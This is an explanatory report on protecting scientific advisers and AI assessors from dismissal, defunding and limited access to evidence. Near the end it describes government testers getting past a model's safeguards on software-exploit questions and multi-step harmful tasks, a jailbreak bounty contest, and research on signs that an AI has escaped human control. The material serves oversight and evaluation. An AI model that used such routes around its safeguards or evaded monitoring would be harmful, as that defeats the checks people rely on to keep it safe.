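Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked in a memo to the White House, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" When Watson's term ended in April 2002, the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won the member governments' vote 76 to 49. American officials said the panel would benefit from a chair from a developing country. That was a respectable argument, since too few scientists from such countries had taken part in the IPCC's early work. The memo shows what someone in the oil industry wanted, but not why the US government acted, and the other governments that voted for Pachauri had their own reasons.

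The change did not soften the findings. In 2001 the IPCC had judged it at least 66% likely that human activity caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to at least 90%. Hundreds of authors wrote the report, and the chair could not overrule them. Removing a chair would matter much more at the International AI Safety Report, where Bengio makes the final decisions on content and the rules set no term for the chair and no grounds for removal.

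David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers on the harms of illegal drugs. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Nutt criticised the decision in a lecture that July and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, the day after the lecture appeared in print. Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", and later that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against its policy. Johnson had a point, because whether cannabis should carry longer sentences is partly a political question. But British law classifies drugs largely by their harm, so Nutt could hardly say how harmful cannabis was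 without implying that it was in the wrong class.

Five more members of the council resigned within two weeks. Nutt founded an independent committee on drugs in January 2010, and that November he and two colleagues published a ranking of drugs in *The Lancet* that put alcohol first for overall harm. The dismissal had given him a larger audience, though it might have done more to silence someone without a university post.

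It also led the government to publish its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Under these principles, advisers may discuss their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy, but must respect the government's right to decide. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published. Neither side should undermine mutual trust. This last rule worried some scientists because a minister can always claim to have lost trust in someone. The principles don't list grounds for dismissal. An adviser who thinks a minister has broken them can complain to the department's chief scientist, and then to the government's chief scientific adviser and the science minister, all of whom work for the same government as the minister.

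### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and American insurers must pay for those it recommends. On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said this would restore public trust and accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. He also pointed out that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The members had staggered terms, which are supposed to prevent any one administration from replacing a whole committee at once.

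Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. The new committee voted to stop routinely recommending COVID vaccines and to leave hepatitis B vaccination of most newborns up to their parents. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without a recommendation from ACIP, bypassing even the members Kennedy had chosen.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). This 1972 law covers most groups of outsiders that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice. Such a group must have a charter, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its records available. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and suited to the work. Neither the official who appoints them nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the group's advice.

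On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, the federal judge in the case, concluded that the new committee probably broke this law (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Even on the most generous reading, only six of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. ACIP's own plan for balanced membership called for a wide search, letters of recommendation, forms on outside interests and a review by a steering committee. This process had usually taken about two years, but Kennedy's appointments took less than four months, and the government did not explain why it had ignored the plan. In December 2025 the government dropped the federal regulatory requirement that every advisory committee have such a plan.

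The medical groups wanted Murphy to bar the committee from meeting. The government argued that if the committee was unbalanced, he should suspend only enough members to correct the imbalance. Murphy thought the first remedy was too intrusive, and the second would have left a judge to decide which members stayed. He suspended 13 appointments, but not those of two members Kennedy had added after the groups filed their motion. He also suspended the new committee's votes and the January vaccination schedule. The order was preliminary, pending a full decision.

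None of the 17 dismissed experts had brought the case, and none got a seat back. FACA gives the public a claim to a balanced committee but gives members no right to stay on it. A health secretary who had replaced the 17 with equally qualified people after a proper search would have had a much stronger defence.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Justice Department complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, some appeal judges also seemed to have doubts about the order. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. By then ACIP had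 not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

Doctors still need the committee's advice. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky told a conference that nobody was dealing with questions such as whether to give an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. The publisher is a plaintiff, but both sides agree that the committee has stopped working. The health department has also narrowed ACIP's role through a new charter, which it can do regardless of what the court decides about the members. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

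### The climate assessment and its rival

A 1990 law requires the US government to assess how climate change affects the country at least every four years. On 28 April 2025 the administration dismissed all of the roughly 400 authors then working on the sixth National Climate Assessment, most of them volunteers, telling them by email that it was re-evaluating the report's scope. It didn't criticise anyone's work or cancel the assessment, which would have openly broken the law. The authors had no salaries or fixed terms to defend.

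At about the same time, Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In a report published in July, the scientists questioned the severity of global warming. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the report to support a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health.

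The five agreed to write only if neither Wright nor any other official had editorial control, and they said that the department kept to this condition. That may well be true, because Wright already knew their published views and had little reason to edit their work. Safeguards for a panel's text and its members' jobs are of little use when the commissioner can pick a small group that shares the commissioner's views. The government had just dismissed a much larger group of authors, which would have been harder to fill with like-minded people.

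Two environmental organisations sued under FACA in August 2025. Wright dissolved the group three weeks later, but the case continued. The government argued that the law did not apply because officials had met the scientists merely to exchange facts or information. In September, Judge William Young ruled in *Order* (2025) that this exemption was for looser gatherings, such as a 1970s White House programme that brought in different people every two weeks. Wright's group had written a report with advice on climate policy, and Young thought that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry". But he refused an immediate injunction because the organisations could still challenge the EPA's final decision.

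In January 2026 Young ordered the government to name the federal employees who had commented on the draft. On January 30 he ruled that the group had been an advisory committee under the Act. Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco* reports that the department had not denied failing to hold open meetings, provide open records or keep the group balanced, and that Young treated these violations as established. But he was also satisfied that the government had repaired the harm by disclosing the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The ruling came six months after the report, and the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February.

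The two cases show how much a FACA remedy depends on what a committee has produced. ACIP's votes had legal effects that Murphy could suspend. Young could make the department open its files, but people had already read the report. Courts have sometimes barred agencies from relying on an unlawful committee's work. That would be the more useful remedy against a rival AI panel, but it would have to come before the agency made its decision.

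FACA also leaves out many of the people who assess AI. It would cover a group of professors whom the Commerce Department asked for advice on frontier models, but not the department's own testers, because they are government employees. Their protection has to come from employment rules or the statute that creates their office.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of some American agencies by letting the president remove them only "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of any of these. Her termination letter called her continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

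On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that Trump could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority read the Constitution as giving all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and therefore be removable at will. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the majority counted as executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal.

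The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". In a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld for-cause protection for the bank's governors. Trump had accused one of them, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud, which she denied. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the administration lost because it had not given her a chance to argue her case. A for-cause rule without a hearing would be weak, since a president could nearly always allege a cause.

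The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress separated from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974. Trump had already dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The commission is still outside any department that promotes reactors, but this separation offers much less protection against a president who promotes them.

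It is less clear whether Congress can protect purely scientific advisers. The majority did not fully define executive power, but wrote that an agency exercises it when it carries out a law "against private parties". A panel that only reports on AI risks doesn't do that, so Congress may still be able to protect its members, though this inference is fairly uncertain. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. However, his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, which are not much like a scientific panel.

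If the inference is right, the more power Congress gives an AI assessor over companies, the less it can protect the assessor's head from dismissal by the president. An assessor that could compel a company to hand over a model, for example, would be acting against a private party.

The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and ordinary civil servants. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out the answer. The Congressional Research Service lists powers that Congress keeps, such as requiring the Senate's consent to appointments or setting a minimum number of members for a decision. A minimum would stop a president from dismissing most of a board and acting through the one or two members who remain. But it would also let the president stop the board from making decisions by dismissing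 enough members and not replacing them.

### Two departures from CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He left after four days, and the department then appointed Chris Fall. Accounts differ on why Burns left.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer also describes a White House intervention, and links it partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports a milder version from the Commerce Department. An unnamed official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and the department had reportedly picked Fall while Burns was still completing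 the formalities of joining. On this account, the department changed its mind about a new recruit, but both versions could be true, since the White House could have told it to do so.

A recent job at Anthropic is a conflict of interest for someone who will test Anthropic's models, though the usual remedy is recusal. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but none of these reports cites that as an objection. The government was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time, so hostility to the company is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources rather than a published decision.

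Fall resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, and one of its officials said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST since 30 June, also became CAISI's acting head. The official's explanation is believable, because a new NIST director might reasonably want to choose his own deputy for AI testing. Fall left the month after the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but none of these accounts connects the two events.

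The centre had three heads in about four months. Even if every change had an innocent explanation, a scientist there with an unwelcome result could not know who would be in charge when it was ready, or whether that person would defend it. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre's role into law. This would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make its director harder to remove.

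### Comparing the protections

A fixed term protects an expert from dismissal only as far as the rules stop the government from ending it early. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees America's main funder of basic research outside medicine, serve for six years, according to the American Institute of Physics. The White House removed all of them on 24 April 2026. Fixed terms do more to prevent quiet pressure over renewal, especially if nobody can serve twice, because an expert who can't be reappointed has no reason to please whoever makes the appointments. But a one-term limit means that a panel loses its members just when they have become good at the work.

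A rule allowing removal only for cause directly addresses dismissal for an unwelcome finding, provided someone outside the government can decide whether the cause is genuine. British ministers could adopt such a rule for their advisers without the constitutional problem that Congress now faces. The grounds need careful drafting, because "loss of confidence" would have covered Nutt's dismissal, while "serious misconduct or failure to do the work" would not.

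A duty to give written reasons is much weaker but would be easy to introduce almost anywhere. The White House did not explain why it had removed the science board until Monday afternoon, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). Having to give reasons would not necessarily prevent dismissals, since Kennedy gave his at once when he dismissed 17 people. But others can check a published reason, and an official who has to sign one may hesitate if the real reason is embarrassing. In Burns's case, outsiders would have learned from a signed statement whether the problem was a conflict of interest or a quarrel with his former employer.

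Appointment by someone other than the user of the advice seems to be the hardest protection to get around. Under an old rule of American law, the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise. Kennedy appointed ACIP's members and could dismiss them, but no minister can dismiss a committee appointed by the National Academies. In 2025 the Academies paid for their own review of the evidence on greenhouse gases, which found the evidence of harm beyond scientific dispute. They published it on 17 September, while the government's climate assessment had no authors. The UN Panel has some of the same protection, since the General Assembly appointed its members for three years and no single government can recall one. However, an outside appointing body may have its own biases, and ministers may find it easier to ignore experts they did not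 help choose.

None of these measures stops a government from dissolving a panel or creating a rival one. A statute that requires the work makes dissolution harder, but the climate assessment was required by statute and its authors were still dismissed. Rules on openness and balance are more useful against a rival panel than tenure is.

### The case for letting ministers dismiss advisers

Voters can remove a minister but not a scientist. Roberts made a similar argument in *Slaughter*, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. He argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use the president's power, because voters can hold them to account only through the president. A new government may also inherit a panel that its predecessor filled with allies. If it can't remove those members, it is left with advisers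 whom its ministers don't trust and may stop consulting.

The case for political control of an expert body is stronger when the body decides more. ACIP's recommendations determine which vaccines insurers must cover, so Kennedy had a better claim to control its membership than Johnson had to control Nutt's opinions. But ministers can reject an AI risk assessor's finding and defend that choice to voters. If they dismiss the assessor instead, they avoid having to explain the choice, which makes them less accountable.

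Tenure protects bad appointments as well as good ones. A law that stopped Kennedy from dismissing the 17 original members of ACIP would also stop a successor from dismissing the 13 whose appointments Murphy suspended. Nine of those 13 appeared to Murphy to lack expertise in vaccines. Secure terms are therefore much easier to defend when someone other than the minister checks the experts' qualifications before their terms begin.

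## Funding

A government that can't dismiss an expert can still stop funding the expert's work. A budget cut attracts less attention than a dismissal, and the official responsible can nearly always justify it by the need to save money.

Funding can bias an assessment in three ways. First, the funder may choose the assessor, which gives anyone who hopes for the next contract a reason to please the funder. If a laboratory criticises a chatbot that a ministry is about to buy for schools, the ministry may hire someone else next time. Second, the funder may withdraw support from an assessor who is already at work. Third, the funder may restrict the money to certain topics. A donor who pays only for research on cyberattacks will probably get a sound chapter on cyberattacks, but readers may never realise that the report has no chapter on fraud because nobody had the money to write one.

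The common sources of money differ in who can cut them and how quickly:

| Source | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, and sometimes the officials who spend it | At the next budget, or within weeks if officials may spend less |
| Multi-year grant | The funder | At renewal, or earlier if the terms allow |
| Levy on industry | The legislature that imposed it | As long as it takes to change the law, or one year if the legislature must release the money annually |
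| Earmarked donation | The donor, who also picks the topic | At the next payment |
| Pooled fund | Each contributor, for its own share | At the next payment |

An annual vote can protect an assessor's funding as well as threaten it. President Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57% for 2026, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. But a president can also try to withhold money that Congress has approved. In August 2025, Trump held back about $4.9 billion of foreign aid by asking Congress to cancel it so late in the financial year that it would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let him keep most of it frozen. This tactic works only on money that is about to expire, so an assessor is safer if it can carry funds over from one year to the next.

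Multi-year grants are only as secure as their termination clauses. American agencies ended thousands of research grants early in 2025.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the payer no longer chooses the assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire an outside firm, which measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the plants picked and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

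In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants carried on as before, and the engineers checked a sample of them too.

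Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, such false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

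The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the same plants got random assignment, payment from a central pool, a higher fee and re-checks at the same time. Only the accuracy bonus came later, and the researchers have some non-experimental evidence that it helped. They expected the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with re-checks. A government that copied only the central pool should not expect an 80% improvement.

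Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The AI assessment closest to the setting they studied is a model test that a company or department arranges for its own product. A public body could assign the tester, pay a fixed fee and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. A synthesis such as the International AI Safety Report is a much weaker match, because nobody can measure the true risk of losing control of AI two weeks later to check the report's conclusions.

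Gujarat's regulator also wanted accurate figures and helped to design the scheme. A government may not want accurate figures about an AI system it has promoted or bought. A central pool would not remove this conflict of interest if the same ministers controlled it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members were tired of relying on the president's agencies for advice about technologies those agencies wanted Congress to fund. The office's designers took care to keep either party from controlling it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with the office's director as a non-voting member. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years but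 could end the term early. Both the board and committee chairs could request studies, and chairs could do so for themselves or on behalf of their committee's senior minority member.

The budget of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. The office produced about 750 reports and papers in 23 years. Its staff worked on each study with contractors and panels of outside experts. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, OTA's assessments went through peer review and set out several policy options, so members of Congress could use them without being told how to vote.

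The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some appeared after Congress had decided. The most damaging was that it was biased. In the 1980s an OTA study cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan, and experts from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage then objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

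Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, having promised smaller government, and they started by cutting Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other bodies could do the same work. A compromise would have moved most of the staff to the Congressional Research Service and cut the cost from $22 million to $15 million, but it failed. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, and the money ran out in February 1996. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving largely symbolic.

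Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so OTA still has a legal mandate and rules for its board, but no money. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

It's hard to say how much the charge of bias contributed to OTA's loss of funding. The new majority needed something to cut, and members who disliked OTA's findings could cite duplication without having to prove the findings wrong. The balanced board could prevent one party from steering the studies, but it could not ensure that a majority would vote for the budget every year. OTA also worked largely for committee chairs, who in the House had all been Democrats for four decades, so few Republicans would miss it. Congress still needed technology assessments and later turned to the Government Accountability Office for them. In 2019, that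 agency planned to expand its new science team from 49 analysts to 140.

### The IPCC without American money

The IPCC relies on a trust fund of voluntary government contributions. For many years the United States was the largest contributor. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, European governments increased their contributions, and the sixth assessment came out in full between 2021 and 2023. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

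The fund could replace American money partly because it needs little. It pays for meetings, a small secretariat and travel for experts from developing countries, which come to several million Swiss francs a year. The report authors' universities and institutes pay their salaries. Host governments pay for the technical support units, so losing a host, as one unit did in 2025, can do more damage than losing a donor. Tucker and colleagues consider government approval of the IPCC's summaries a bigger threat to its independence than funding.

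The World Health Organization had much more to lose, because its budget is far larger and comes mostly from voluntary contributions, which donors have largely tied to particular programmes. With its largest donor leaving, it cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Other governments could not easily make up the difference, and money given for polio vaccination does not automatically pay for the staff who assess the next pandemic.

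American withdrawals may also affect the UN Panel on AI. UNESCO supplies some of the panel's secretariat, and it is due to lose about 8% of its budget when the United States leaves at the end of December 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a rivalry between UN agencies. As donations shrink, that rivalry gives each agency a financial reason to want AI among its responsibilities, whether or not this influences what the panel writes.

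### What the AI bodies receive

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a loan, spread over two years, that the Technology Modernization Fund awarded in July 2024. MeriTalk explains that Congress set up the fund in 2017 to help agencies modernise their technology. A third of the centre's budget therefore comes from a loan that will soon run out, and any repayment could reduce what the centre can spend later.

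Transformer estimates that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million a year, or roughly £65 million to £70 million. The British government promised when it launched the institute in 2023 to continue funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. British departments also get multi-year spending plans. This gives the institute a better basis for hiring than CAISI has, but ministers decide whether it still needs the money, and they can usually move funds within a department.

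The other bodies depend on larger institutions. Britain pays for much of the International AI Safety Report by supplying most of its secretariat. The European Commission funds the EU's scientific panel from a budget that EU governments and the European Parliament plan seven years at a time. No single government could end the panel's funding within a year, although the Commission could decide to spend less on it.

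The UN Panel named its funders in its preliminary report: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that the report gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from in-kind support, so a reader could not tell whether the panel would survive losing Spain's support. They also found it somewhat awkward that three rich governments and a technology fortune pay for a panel that warns about the concentration of power over AI. The website that published their article has also received Omidyar money, as its editor disclosed. Few foundations pay for this kind of work, so such overlaps are hard to avoid.

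Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can link a government's donation to a particular output. This would help most with the thematic briefs. If Japan funded a brief on AI in elder care, for example, readers would wonder whether the money had made its conclusions more optimistic. However, pooling does not make it harder for a government to withdraw.

### CAISI's budget as a worked example

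On paper, the director of NIST could remove $10 million of CAISI's $15 million within a year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording that Congress agreed for 2026, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Because this wording sets no minimum for the testing centre, the director could spend its share on other AI research and still comply with both figures. Congress could also refuse the $10 million in the next budget, but that takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

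Under the budget agreement, agencies need the appropriations committees' approval to reduce or move money for listed activities, and must give 45 days' notice of layoffs. It's uncertain how well these rules protect an amount with no minimum, so the worst case assumes that they fail. An order on the first day of the financial year would then remove $10 million of the $15 million, or 67%. An order six months later, with half the money spent, would remove $5 million, or 33% of the year's budget. The loan is safer from this official because it comes from a fund outside the Commerce Department.

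The following table compares these cases with three other ways to provide the same $15 million a year:

| Design | Lost within a year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement, order on the first day | $10 million | 67% |
| Present arrangement, order after six months | $5 million | 33% |
| Three overlapping three-year grants of $5 million a year, with one due for renewal each year | $5 million | 33% |
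| Pool with five equal contributors, one of which leaves | $3 million | 20% |
| The same pool, with each contribution split into three overlapping three-year grants | $1 million | 7% |

With overlapping grants, a hostile funder needs three years to withdraw all of the centre's money, which gives the centre time to look for other funding. A single three-year grant would be completely safe for two years, but then the whole budget would be up for renewal at once. The scientists would know the renewal date well in advance and, as it approached, might become more careful not to offend the funder.

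These figures depend on two assumptions. The contributors to the pool must give similar amounts, because if one of the five gave $9 million, its departure would cost the centre 60% of its funding. They must also decide independently of one another. If the contributors were the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Defense, State and Homeland Security, the president could tell all five to stop paying. Longer grants with a guaranteed minimum would therefore probably help an American testing centre more than pooling would. Pooling would probably help an international panel more, since many governments can contribute but few can bind their successors.

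Congress may both strengthen and weaken the centre's position. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI for 2027, still without a minimum. NIST would have to use some of that money for a grant programme for secure AI chips that can verify their own location. The programme might be worthwhile, but it would leave less money for testing models. The committee also proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $547 million, or about 30%, which would give its director strong reasons to look for savings everywhere. These proposals are not final. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the progress of a separate bill that would authorise more money.

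### Making AI companies pay

A 0.1% levy on $50 billion of sales by AI companies would raise $50 million a year, over three times CAISI's budget. One objection is that an assessor that depends on the industry for money will be lenient towards it.

The Gujarat auditors were lenient because a plant could take its business elsewhere. Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, points to the same cause. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business to lose. A company that owes a levy by law can't take its business elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet its critics usually complain that it is too strict.

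Companies can still gain influence if they negotiate the terms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. The law expires every five years, so the agency discusses each new version with the industry. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines that came with the fees did harm, even though no company could choose its reviewer or refuse to pay.

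Some dangers of a levy would be greater in AI because a handful of companies would pay most of it. Any of them could lobby hard against it or threaten to delay its products in that country. If the levy rose with sales, the assessor would have a financial interest in the industry's growth, much as the American offshore drilling agency had a stake in the royalties it collected. A fee for each test would be worse, because the assessor could earn more by testing faster.

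A levy does not necessarily free an assessor from politicians either. The US patent office is funded by fees, which the House Appropriations Committee expects to reach $5.16 billion in 2027, but Congress has to release the money every year and has sometimes kept part of it for other purposes. An AI assessor with the same arrangement would depend on the companies for its income and on Congress for permission to spend it.

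A legislature could avoid most of these problems by fixing the assessor's budget for several years and funding it through a levy, divided among the companies by a published formula. The tax authority would collect the money, and the assessor would receive the same amount however many models it tested or failed. The companies could still lobby to repeal the levy, but they would have to do so in public, and they couldn't reduce their payments in response to a single unwelcome test result. A multi-year budget from general taxation would be simpler and would give the companies less to negotiate over, so the case for a levy is strongest where the legislature won't provide such a budget.

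## Access to models and evidence

An assessor with secure funding still needs access to evidence. Climate scientists usually have plenty, because governments and universities collect most of the data and anyone can download much of it. In 2011 Richard Muller, an American physicist who had doubted the temperature records, reanalysed them with his own team and found almost the same warming as earlier studies. Outsiders could not check an AI company's claims about a new model in this way, because the company holds the model, the test results and the records of how customers use it.

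*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) identifies 12 signs that an AI system may have escaped human control, such as strange conversations that users post online. But many of the most revealing traces are private, including developers' internal logs. The paper argues for monitoring that doesn't depend on developers, while accepting that public information alone isn't enough to detect an escape quickly or with much confidence.

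Security agencies hold other evidence. If an intelligence service learns that a hostile state has used a chatbot to plan an attack, UK AISI may hear about it, but the UN Panel's 40 members probably won't. The White House has also introduced a classified review of frontier models' cyber capabilities, and outside scientists may never see the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, helped to shape the review. They commented jointly on a draft of the rules, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the White House reportedly agreed not to interfere with their A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a model during development.

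### One test from agreement to report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It offers the same model with fewer restrictions to approved organisations as Mythos 5. UK AISI tested both versions before release, but such tests are voluntary in Britain, so Anthropic could have refused.

The company also decides what testers receive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes generous terms. Over the previous year, Anthropic had given government testers access to early versions of its safeguards, models with and without those safeguards, internal documents on known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters used to decide whether to block a request.

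Testers need access to a version of the model without safeguards to measure how dangerous it could become. When a model with safeguards doesn't explain an attack, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. If the safeguards blocked it, someone may find a way around them later.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when outside evaluators used the public Fable 5, filters kept some of their prompts from reaching the model. Depending on how the evaluators connected, they got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in one tool only a separate log recorded the switch. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 70 of 100 test problems, but the filters block 20, including 15 it could have solved. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will give Fable 5 a score of 55 instead of 70. If Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions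 and gets eight right, the score will be 63, which is still too low and includes another model's answers.

UK AISI tested the final launch version but had little time. Within a few hours, its testers found a way past the safeguards for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. After about two days, they could also make the model take several harmful steps in a row, but not complete a long attack. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window". It added that the time taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new setting.

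Other tests had been more reassuring. Anthropic had run a public contest with a reward for breaking the safeguards, and about 100,000 attempts produced no general method and only two methods that worked on particular tasks. A panel that saw only the contest results would have rated the safeguards more highly than a panel that also had UK AISI's result.

Anthropic published the institute's findings in the model's system card, the technical report that a developer issues with a new model. The card included the unflattering result and the institute's caveats, but Anthropic decided what went into it. UK AISI can publish separately, and a minister told the House of Lords that it does. Its stated policy since 2024 has been to publish only part of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that could harm national security. Someone has to judge what counts as a commercial secret, and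 the company knows the most about the subject and gains the most from a broad definition.

### The answer in the House of Lords

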